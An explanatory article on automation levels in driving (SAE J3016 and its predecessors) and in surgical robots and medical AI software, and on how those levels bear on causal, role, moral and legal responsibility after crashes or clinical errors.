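# Levels of automation in vehicles and medicine, and who is responsible after an incident

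## Dividing a task between a person and a machine

A level of automation describes which parts of a task a machine is designed to perform and which parts remain with a person. The best-known levels are for road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in a document called J3016. Medicine has several scales, some for software that advises clinicians and others for surgical robots. Engineers and clinicians use these scales to describe machines, but legislators and lawyers have since borrowed some of them to decide who should be held responsible for a crash or a clinical error. People disagree about whether the scales suit that purpose.

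On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free feature that steers and controls speed. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. One driver saw it and changed lanes, according to an early account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Ford hit the Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered in the moments before impact, the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag reported from the NTSB's March 2026 findings.

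By the usual account of such features, noticing the Honda was the driver's job. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes these features as coming "with an understanding that the driver performs the rest of the driving task", and the rest includes watching for hazards. But the NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to the crash, and it asked Ford and federal regulators for better systems to detect a distracted driver. Ford's spokesperson replied, in a CNN story carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise."

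In an invented but ordinary medical case, a radiologist reads chest scans with software that marks suspicious spots. On one scan the software marks a harmless nodule and misses a small tumour. The radiologist examines the marked spot, judges it harmless and signs the report. A year later the tumour has spread, and here too the patient's family will ask whose job it was to notice. The manufacturer can reply that its software only advises, and the radiologist that the hospital bought the software to catch what a tired reader misses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clinician in such arrangements as a "safeguard" at the end of a long chain of decisions about design, development and deployment.

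### From the Fitts list to the ten levels

Specialists in human–machine systems call deciding whether a person or a machine should perform each of a system's functions "function allocation". An early attempt at a general answer came from air traffic control. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951) compared people with the machines of the day in eleven short statements, which became known as the Fitts list.

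| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
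| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave everything else to the person. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do", as de Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Their caution was justified, since the list puts perceiving patterns in the human column and hospitals now buy radiology software to do it.

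The 1951 report also uses the word "responsibility" in a way that still causes confusion. It sought a general answer to "the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines". "Responsibility" here meant work, and a few pages later the report refers to a division of labour. But the word can also mean blame, so readers can easily suppose that whoever is given the work must also take the blame.

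De Winter and Dodou collect the objections critics have raised to the list over the decades, including that some tasks suit both people and machines, or neither, and that a fixed list does not account for work that passes back and forth between them. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can match to tasks. They argue that exploiting a computer's strength creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than removing an existing one. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate what machines do better, and that many of the more elaborate methods have been tested only in laboratories.

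The defence concerns what designers do and the objection concerns what happens to the person afterwards, so both can be right. The objection matters more for questions of responsibility. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. In what she called the "classic" approach, the operator keeps responsibility for abnormal conditions. The driver in San Antonio had that kind of job, since the car steered itself down an interstate but the driver had to respond to a stationary Honda.

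The Fitts list also assigns each function entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates remotely under water, where visibility is poor. No robot could do this work alone, but a computer could take over some of it, so the report uses a scale of ten levels to describe how the operator and the computer divide the work.

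At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action and the person decides. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and notifies the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone. (Levels 2 and 3 offer the person a longer menu of options; levels 8 and 9 ration the notifications.)

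The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal for blame. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time, so someone who was looking elsewhere has in effect allowed the action.

Researchers have since applied the scale far beyond its original undersea setting. In *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, Lopes, Faria and Santos (2024) used it to grade predictive and advisory software in 43 studies. The criteria they had to write for each level expose a weakness in the scale, which is that it doesn't measure the same thing throughout. Their level 3 adds an analytical ability, prediction, to level 2, while their level 6 differs from level 5 in whether the software needs approval before it acts. Levels 7 to 10 have identical conditions and differ only in their short descriptions,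 which concern how much the system reports back. The grades also depended on the kind of work the software did, with higher levels found mostly among components that predict and lower ones among components that recommend what to do.

### Four stages instead of one number

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that grades automation separately at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another, so its description consists of four grades.

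Suppose two programs each propose a single diagnosis from a CT scan, which may consist of several hundred cross-sectional images. The radiologist can accept or reject either proposal, so both programs are at level 4 of the ten-level scale. With the first program, the radiologist scrolls through every image. The second program shows the radiologist only twenty images that it has selected.

| Stage | First program | Second program |
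|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radiologist views every image | Program selects twenty images |
| Analysing | Program and radiologist, on the full scan | Program on the full scan, radiologist on twenty images |
| Deciding | Program proposes, radiologist decides | Program proposes, radiologist decides |
| Acting | Radiologist signs the report | Radiologist signs the report |

If the tumour is visible only on an image that the second program left out, only the radiologist using the first program had a chance to see it, even though both programs have the same single number, 4.

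The profile also shows how different the two opening cases are, although both could fairly be called "partial automation". The Ford steered and held its speed, while the person was supposed to watch the road and identify hazards. The car also has sensors, so the first stage was not divided cleanly between them. In the hospital, the software did much of the looking, and the person still made the decision and signed off on it.

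The stage a designer automates also affects how well people perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an early experimental study, criticizes earlier work for assigning each task to either the human or the machine, and tests intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved.

The division of a task can also change while the task is under way. *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes cars that adjust their automation to the state of the driver and the road. It distinguishes traded control, where the person and the machine work on the same task at different times, from shared control, where they work on it together. When control is traded, any later inquiry has to consider the moment of handover, since who is driving may change from one second to the next.

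### Four senses of "responsible"

Even a perfect record of who was doing what does not settle what "responsible" means. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses of the word.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main or only one. Under one suggested test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda, the driver's inaction and the software's failure to brake would all meet this test. Machines and events such as storms can be causally responsible.

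Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, so "Whose job was it to notice?" is a question about role. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI, quotes a similar question from a declaration on responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" According to Porter and colleagues, a machine can have tasks but no duties, because the law does not treat it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Levels of automation concern role responsibility because they allocate tasks.

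*What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, lists three ways the allocation of duties can be faulty: nobody has the duty, more than one party has it, or nobody has communicated it. Porter and colleagues add that a fairly assigned duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an automated vehicle instantaneously. One can therefore ask whether a driver or a radiologist had a reasonable job before asking whether they did it badly.

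This account of moral responsibility has two steps. First, an outcome is attributable to a person only if they helped cause it, had a practical choice, and could foresee the consequences. Second, the person deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The outcome would probably not be attributable to the radiologist who saw only twenty images and had no reason to suspect the selection.

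Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Criminal liability generally requires both a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability but never enough by itself. However, *What's my role?* notes that under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong without having contributed to it. For example, a hospital may have to pay for its radiologist's mistake.

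Most disputes over automated driving and clinical software that reach civil courts are about negligence or product liability. A person or company is negligent if it owed the injured party a duty of care, breached that duty by failing to act as a reasonable person in the same role would, and so caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The claimant must prove all of these elements. Because negligence concerns conduct, the defendant may be a driver, a clinician, a hospital or a manufacturer.

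Under product liability, a manufacturer is legally responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product. Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove the defect and its link to the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In US law, the defect can be in the design or the warnings as well as in a part, so a feature that works as its engineers intended may still be defective. Ford's statement that investigators found no equipment failures would not, on its own, defeat a claim that the design of BlueCruise let drivers stop watching the road.

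## How SAE J3016 defines the six driving levels

Under J3016, BlueCruise, the Ford feature in the San Antonio crash, is Level 2, or "partial driving automation". The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). SAE wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Neither body has replaced its version, but ISO has marked its own for revision, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor project that began in August 2023.

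### What counts as driving

SAE borrows from John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is planning whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, which includes choosing a speed, checking mirrors and deciding when to overtake. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions, such as the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane.

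The dynamic driving task (DDT) covers the tactical and operational parts of driving but not the strategic part, so navigation software that picks the route has no effect on a car's level. Within the DDT, SAE lists steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals. It calls monitoring and responding together object and event detection and response (OEDR). It sorts features into levels mostly by steering (lateral control), speed (longitudinal control) and OEDR.

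These parts overlap a little, because a feature that keeps a car in its lane has to detect the lane markings, and one that keeps a safe gap has to detect the car ahead. SAE therefore describes Level 1 and Level 2 features as having "limited" OEDR, meaning they cannot recognize or respond to some events. The driver has to handle those events, and so has to watch for everything, because nobody can know in advance which hazards the feature will miss.

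By the same logic, SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A temporary lapse by a Level 1 or Level 2 feature does not count if it comes from an inherent limit of the design. So if BlueCruise missed the stopped Honda because of such a limit, that was not a system failure under SAE's definition.

SAE also defines fallback, which is what has to happen when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. Either someone takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. SAE keeps fallback separate from the DDT because a system may be able to drive but not handle its own failure. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on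 a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### The six levels

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
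| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. SAE calls Level 1 and Level 2 features "driver support" because the person is driving the whole time, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3 up, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task (DDT) while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International's magazine editors in 2021 that the committee wanted "a very bright line" between the two groups.

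At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise the system but has to take over when it issues a "request to intervene". SAE calls the required state of mind receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it. The user must also be receptive to obvious faults in the vehicle, even without a request. SAE expects the user to feel the car pull to one side and take over if a front tyre bursts in slow traffic, but not to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

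A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to take over. The car may also have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy for when the user never responds, such as stopping in its lane and switching on the hazard lamps. SAE treats this strategy as a function of the vehicle and places it outside the levels, so a feature can qualify as Level 3 without one.

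Some Level 3 features can sometimes reach a safe stop by themselves. Wendling's example was a car that pulls onto the shoulder after a fault but cannot do so on a bridge without one. A Level 4 feature must manage the fallback itself whenever one is needed, so the person in the driver's seat becomes a passenger. A Level 4 motorway feature may still alert this passenger that the motorway is about to end. SAE does not call this a request to intervene, because the car stops itself if the passenger sleeps through the alert.

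Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its ODD. A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever and in whatever conditions a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over for a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm, because such a person could not drive through them either.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The 2021 edition names the roles of people who work remotely with vehicles that have nobody at the wheel. A remote driver performs some or all of the DDT without sitting at the pedals and steering wheel. A remote fallback-ready user waits for requests from a Level 3 vehicle. At Levels 4 and 5, a dispatcher puts the vehicle into service, and a remote assistant gives it information or advice when it encounters a situation it cannot handle.

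A remote driver can be standing next to the car or even sitting in its back seat. SAE International describes a Level 2 parking feature that works while the driver stands beside the car and holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, this remote driver has to release the button. A Level 4 parking feature may look the same to a bystander, who sees an empty car moving slowly towards a space. But nobody is driving that car, and the person who sent it off is only its dispatcher.

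The difference between driving and assisting can also decide the level. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle is Level 3. If they instead send instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4.

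However, having a person drive the vehicle remotely does not always lower its level. SAE also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that has a fault and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver returns it to its yard. It remains Level 4 because it reached the safe stop without help. A feature that relies on a remote person for the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3.

A remote assistant can contribute to a crash without driving. In another of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, recognizes an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS performs the whole DDT throughout. If the assistant mistook a solid object for an empty bag, that mistake would help cause the collision, even though the assistant had no driving task. The assistant's duties would have to come from a source other than the level's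 definition, such as an employer's procedures.

### Classifying one car with several features

A car might have ordinary cruise control, highway assistance that requires hands on the wheel, a traffic-jam feature that lets the driver look away, and automated valet parking. SAE's criteria form a sequence of questions, and for most features the first "no" determines the level. For comparison, the table also includes adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead.

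| Feature | Sustained steering or speed control? | Both at once? | Complete OEDR? | Fallback? | Limited ODD? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | No | | | | | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | No | | | | 1 |
| Hands-on highway assistance | Yes | Yes | No | | | 2 |
| Eyes-off traffic-jam feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | | 3 |
| Automated valet parking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

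Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because the higher levels require "sustained" control. It can hold a speed for hours, but SAE counts control as sustained only if the feature also responds to events outside the car, and ordinary cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0 because it responds to outside events only for a moment.

A system's level does not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Hands-free BlueCruise and the hands-on assistance in this example are both Level 2 because the driver has to complete the OEDR in both. Wendling put Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free feature, at the same level. She explained that it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

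SAE classifies features rather than cars because one car can have features at several levels, and it discourages phrases such as "autonomous vehicle". On one commute, the owner of this car could be a driver in the city and remain one with highway assistance on. The owner could then become a fallback-ready user in the traffic jam, a driver again when it clears, and a dispatcher at the entrance to the car park.

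Suppose the jam clears, the car issues a request to intervene, and two seconds later it hits a lorry. By SAE's definitions the system was still driving, because a Level 3 system should continue driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the collision comes after twenty seconds with no response from the user, it is unclear whether the system was still driving, because SAE requires it to disengage "an appropriate time" after the request but gives no figure. An investigator would need a record of which feature was on, when the request came and when the system stopped driving.

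### Expected roles and declared levels

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law. It gives the same warning about its table of who does what. But the document's stated purposes include clarifying the human driver's role and settling the scope of laws and regulations, and SAE wants the terms to be useful to lawyers as well as engineers. SAE evidently hoped that legislators would adopt its vocabulary, while leaving them to decide what duties or penalties should go with each role.

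SAE J3016 also defines roles by what people are expected to do, whether or not they do it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver" despite neglecting it. Similarly, a Level 3 user who improperly falls asleep remains the fallback-ready user. This makes sense for a scheme that assigns tasks, since otherwise people could escape a task by failing to do it. But it also means that the level of automation is not evidence of what anyone was doing before a crash.

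J3016 is not entirely consistent on this point. It defines the fallback-ready user as someone who is qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to requests. A sleeping person is not receptive, so on a literal reading, a car whose user has dozed off has no fallback-ready user. The later discussion of the sleeping user shows that SAE meant the role the user is expected to play, but a lawyer who quoted only the definition could argue the opposite.

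These expectations come from the system's design and the manufacturer's instructions to the user. An owner's manual that tells the driver to keep watching the road therefore helps create the role that Level 2 describes. SAE's criteria do not include Porter and colleagues' requirement that a duty be achievable, so a feature can be Level 2 even if hardly anyone could supervise it for an hour without their attention drifting.

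The manufacturer also chooses the level. According to SAE, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level, so the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. For example, Level 4 differs from Level 3 because the car will stop safely whenever necessary, which a road test can't prove even if the car stops safely a hundred times. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level either, so a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle.

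The same rule covers prototypes. When a test driver supervises a Level 4 feature that is still in development, SAE says it is incorrect to call the feature Level 2. The test driver's work is still much like that of a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road and intervene when the system makes a mistake. SAE's table of roles lists the person inside a vehicle with a Level 4 feature engaged as a passenger, which would be a badly wrong description of the test driver's duties. The operator of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was there to supervise the system.

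SAE also warns that the level numbers are "nominal", meaning that they name the levels without ranking them, so Level 4 is not better or more advanced than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE rejects fractions such as 2.5, and Wendling told SAE International that the "Level 2-plus" some suppliers advertise does not exist. For the same reason, the numbers do not imply that a driver's share of the blame shrinks by equal steps from 0 to 5.

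Finally, SAE prefers to say who performs the DDT, which leaves open who could have stopped the car. It avoids saying that a person or a system "has control" because "control" has too many meanings in engineering and law, where "actual physical control" can be a separate term. Saying that a driver "does not have control" could also wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the car. A Level 3 user is not performing the DDT but can take it back on request. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example in a tight curve or a close convoy, where a human driver might not react fast enough.

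### Where the levels came from

Much of the SAE scale comes from a legal study, although SAE calls the scale technical. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) convened a group to examine the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The group distinguished five categories, from "driver only" to "fully automated". The English version of the study appeared in 2013. In May of that year, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a policy statement with its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

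| BASt | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0, no automation | 0, no driving automation |
| Assisted | 1, function-specific automation | 1, driver assistance |
| Partially automated | 2, combined function automation | 2, partial driving automation |
| Highly automated | 3, limited self-driving automation | 3, conditional driving automation |
| Fully automated | 3 or 4 | 4, high driving automation |
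| No equivalent | 4, full self-driving automation | 5, full driving automation |

In the last two rows, SAE's levels match NHTSA's only roughly. NHTSA's top level required a vehicle to drive itself for an entire trip, so a feature that drives only on motorways could be Level 4 under SAE's definitions and Level 3 under NHTSA's. Similar names can also refer to different levels. BASt's "highly automated" corresponds to SAE's Level 3, while SAE calls Level 4 "high driving automation".

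SAE International says that it largely adopted the BASt categories, adding a sixth level, new names and supporting definitions such as the DDT. It published the first J3016 in January 2014 as an "information report" (In Compliance, *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*). SAE later replaced that edition's term "driving modes" with ODD, judging the older term too imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that limit where a feature can work.

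The September 2016 revision of SAE J3016 states that momentary interventions, such as those of active safety systems, are not driving automation. NHTSA's 2013 scheme had given electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as an example of Level 1. NHTSA replaced its own levels with SAE's in September 2016. SAE revised the standard again in June 2018.

For the 2021 edition, SAE and ISO set up a joint working group with representatives from nine countries, according to SAE International's announcement. The group added the terms for remote work and tried to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Earlier editions had restricted vehicles designed for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3 if a remote fallback-ready user can notice both the system's requests and evident failures in the vehicle.

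### Objections to the definitions

One objection is that a single number describes both who does which part of the driving and where the feature works. SAE accepts that the two are independent and says it combined them for simplicity. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 changes what the person does, but the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the conditions in which the system can drive. The ten-level undersea scale has a similar flaw.

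SAE's remedy is to state the ODD alongside the level, as in "Level 3, in heavy traffic on motorways". This restores the missing information, but it doesn't show who must keep the feature within its limits. Level 3 and Level 4 features have to monitor their own limits and prevent anyone from using them outside those limits. Level 1 and Level 2 features don't have to, and the driver decides whether switching them on is appropriate. If a driver uses a Level 2 motorway feature on a country road and crashes, J3016 treats the decision to use it there as the driver's, even if the manufacturer could easily have blocked it.

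Another complaint about Level 3 is that it allows people to stop paying attention and then depends on them to take over. SAE's answer is that the system should not hand over in the middle of an emergency, but should deal with the danger first. Braking for a car that cuts in, for example, is part of a Level 3 system's normal work. Wendling said that it makes no sense to hand the driving to a person when safety depends on seconds, and that German law already reflected this.

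This answer rules out the least plausible version of Level 3, in which a person looks up from a film to find a lorry across the road, but Level 3 still depends on the person. If a sensor fails or a tyre bursts, someone who has not looked at the road for half an hour has to take over within the time available. SAE stipulates that the request to take over will come early enough for an appropriate response, but whether "several seconds" is enough has to be tested, and researchers have studied this in takeover experiments. SAE says that monitoring the user is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, yet its definition of Level 3 does not require a camera or any other way to check that the user is awake. Because shortcomings do not automatically change the level, a feature whose requests often came too late could still be Level 3.

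Critics have also pointed out that a level based on design intent lets the manufacturer choose its own label. Wendling replied that a company that overclaims, by promising Level 3 and selling a feature that needs constant attention, risks serious liability and is likely to be exposed by its competitors. She also said that a system is not an ADS if the driver has to keep watching for its mistakes, even if it otherwise performs the complete DDT.

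A manufacturer may have more reason to understate a feature's level than to overstate it. At Level 2 the driver is expected to catch whatever the system misses, so a company that calls a very capable feature Level 2 leaves that task, and perhaps the blame, with the customer. SAE J3016 makes this easy because it sets a minimum for what a feature must do at each level, but no maximum. Tesla told California regulators in 2020 that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, although the car could make turns and respond to traffic lights. Some critics regarded it as a higher-level system still under test. Under J3016, the correct level depends on what Tesla intended, so watching the car drive could not settle the dispute.

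I would not put all of this down to bad drafting.

Any scheme that sorts features by what people are supposed to do needs someone to state those roles, and the manufacturer knows the design best. Problems arise when others treat the manufacturer's statement as a finding about who was at fault.

### Two other classifications

Wendling conceded that J3016 is an engineering document not really aimed at the public. SAE publishes a simplified chart, but she said the committee never found a way to draw object and event detection and response (OEDR) correctly. As a result, drivers have trouble understanding OEDR, the part of the driving task that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

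Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, has proposed categories that avoid the problem by describing what the person may do. *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), by Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, sets them out. They are based on whether the driver must keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and whether the vehicle needs a driver at all. There are four: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver.

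A buyer can understand these categories without learning any abbreviations. They also separate hands-free features such as BlueCruise from hands-on assistance, while SAE puts both at Level 2. But a buyer can't tell from "eyes off" alone what happens if the driver ignores a request to take over. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 motorway feature could both let a driver look away, but only the Level 4 feature has to reach a safe stop without help every time.

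Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed four operating modes based on the person's role in keeping the vehicle safe. In driver assistance, the person drives and the vehicle helps. In supervised automation, the vehicle drives and the person has to watch it continuously. In autonomous operation, nobody has to watch. In vehicle testing, a trained safety driver supervises a system under development.

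Applied to the features discussed above, the three schemes compare roughly as follows.

| Feature | SAE | Mobileye | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Level 1 | Eyes on, hands on | Driver assistance |
| Hands-on highway assistance | Level 2 | Eyes on, hands on | Supervised automation |
| BlueCruise | Level 2 | Eyes on, hands off | Supervised automation |
| Eyes-off traffic-jam feature | Level 3 | Eyes off, hands off | Autonomous operation, if nobody has to watch |
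| Automated valet parking | Level 4 | No driver | Autonomous operation |
| Level 4 prototype with a test driver | Level 4 | No separate category | Vehicle testing |

Koopman's testing mode fills the gap SAE leaves around prototypes by treating test driving as a demanding job that requires training, whatever the finished product will be able to do. His modes also describe the Level 2 driver's role more accurately than the phrase "driver support" does, since a person who watches a car steer and brake for an hour is supervising the machine more than being helped by it. They offer less detail about the handover at Level 3, where the person's task changes from waiting to driving within seconds.

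## How the medical autonomy scales are defined

Medicine has no single document like SAE J3016. Since 2017, surgeons, engineers, radiologists and billing experts have written their own scales for different products and purposes. Most of these scales use numbered levels borrowed from SAE, which makes them look more interchangeable than they are. "Level 3" can mean a machine that a clinician has to watch or one that nobody has to watch, depending on the scale.

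### Surgical robots

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Medical robotics* that medical robots, unlike road vehicles, had no defined levels of automation. In this two-page editorial, which grew out of a 2016 meeting, they offered six levels "to stimulate discussions".

At Level 0 the robot only follows commands, as when instruments copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. At Level 1 the robot also guides the movement, for example by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden zone, but the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews them while the surgeon watches. At Level 3 the robot works out possible strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, like a trainee operating in front of a senior surgeon. A Level 5 robot,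 which was still science fiction in 2017, could do everything a general surgeon does.

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is the clearest, because the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. Levels 3 and above depend more on who makes the plan than on who moves the instrument.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) needed tighter definitions to grade real products. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, they recorded who generates the possible actions, selects one, executes it and monitors it for robots cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. These four functions match those in a technical report by the IEC, an international standards body for electrical equipment, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*.

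| Level | Generates the plan | Selects it | Executes and monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with help from the robot |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon, who may revise it | Robot |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

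The surgeon may supervise at any level of autonomy. A Level 4 robot may request help when its uncertainty is too high, but it must be able to finish the operation if the surgeon does nothing. This requirement resembles SAE's Level 4, where the vehicle handles its own fallback.

The two surgical scales have the same level numbers but sometimes differ in what belongs at each. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1 and keep Level 0 for operations without a robot. The da Vinci system, which the surgeon controls entirely, is therefore Level 0 on Yang's scale and Level 1 on Lee's. Yang and colleagues used supervised suturing to illustrate Level 2, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review that describes the surgical levels as the most widely adopted system, mentions it as a Level 3 ability.

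A surgical robot's autonomy level is also a poor guide to how dangerous the procedure is. Lee and colleagues place a robot that mills bone for knee and hip surgery at Level 3, along with one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. They acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

These definitions affect who is responsible for a procedure. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which implies that a surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. Lee and colleagues note that the surgeon is then entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. The term fits the Level 1 robots that make up most of the market, but a Level 2 robot already moves without continuous control. Yang and colleagues saw a further problem at Level 5 and possibly Level 4, where a robot would in effect be practising medicine. Because the FDA regulates devices and leaves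 medical practice to the profession, they suggested that the FDA might certify the robot's design while medical bodies license the robot, as they license human surgeons.

### Software that advises or decides

Much medical software never touches a patient, so a scale based on moving instruments fits it poorly. In 2020 Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed five levels for medical AI in general. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement from their group, describes the model as "risk-based" and intended to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

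The medical scales grade autonomy by who monitors and responds to medical events, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrowly the developer has restricted use by medical field, health system and patients. These criteria correspond closely to SAE's object and event detection and response (OEDR), fallback, and operational design domain (ODD).

The five levels are data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the software informs a clinician, who decides. At Level 3, the software decides and a clinician is available as backup. At Level 4, it works without backup but only within a limited field, and at Level 5 it could work in any medical setting. Bitterman and her co-authors doubted that anyone would safely reach Level 5 soon, because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every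 new field and population.

They also said that clinicians using assistive software make the final judgement and should be liable for mistakes. For autonomous software, they cited the American Medical Association (AMA), which recommends that developers be liable. At Level 3, they made liability depend on whether the software caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in as backup. This works for simple cases, but not when both contribute to the error, such as when the software asks for help too late and the clinician then picks the wrong drug.

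*When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) states the idea that makes such a scheme attractive: as automation increases, doctors may rely on it more, and responsibility shifts from them to the designers and programmers. But it questions whether "autonomy" is the right word for algorithms that depend on so many people's decisions.

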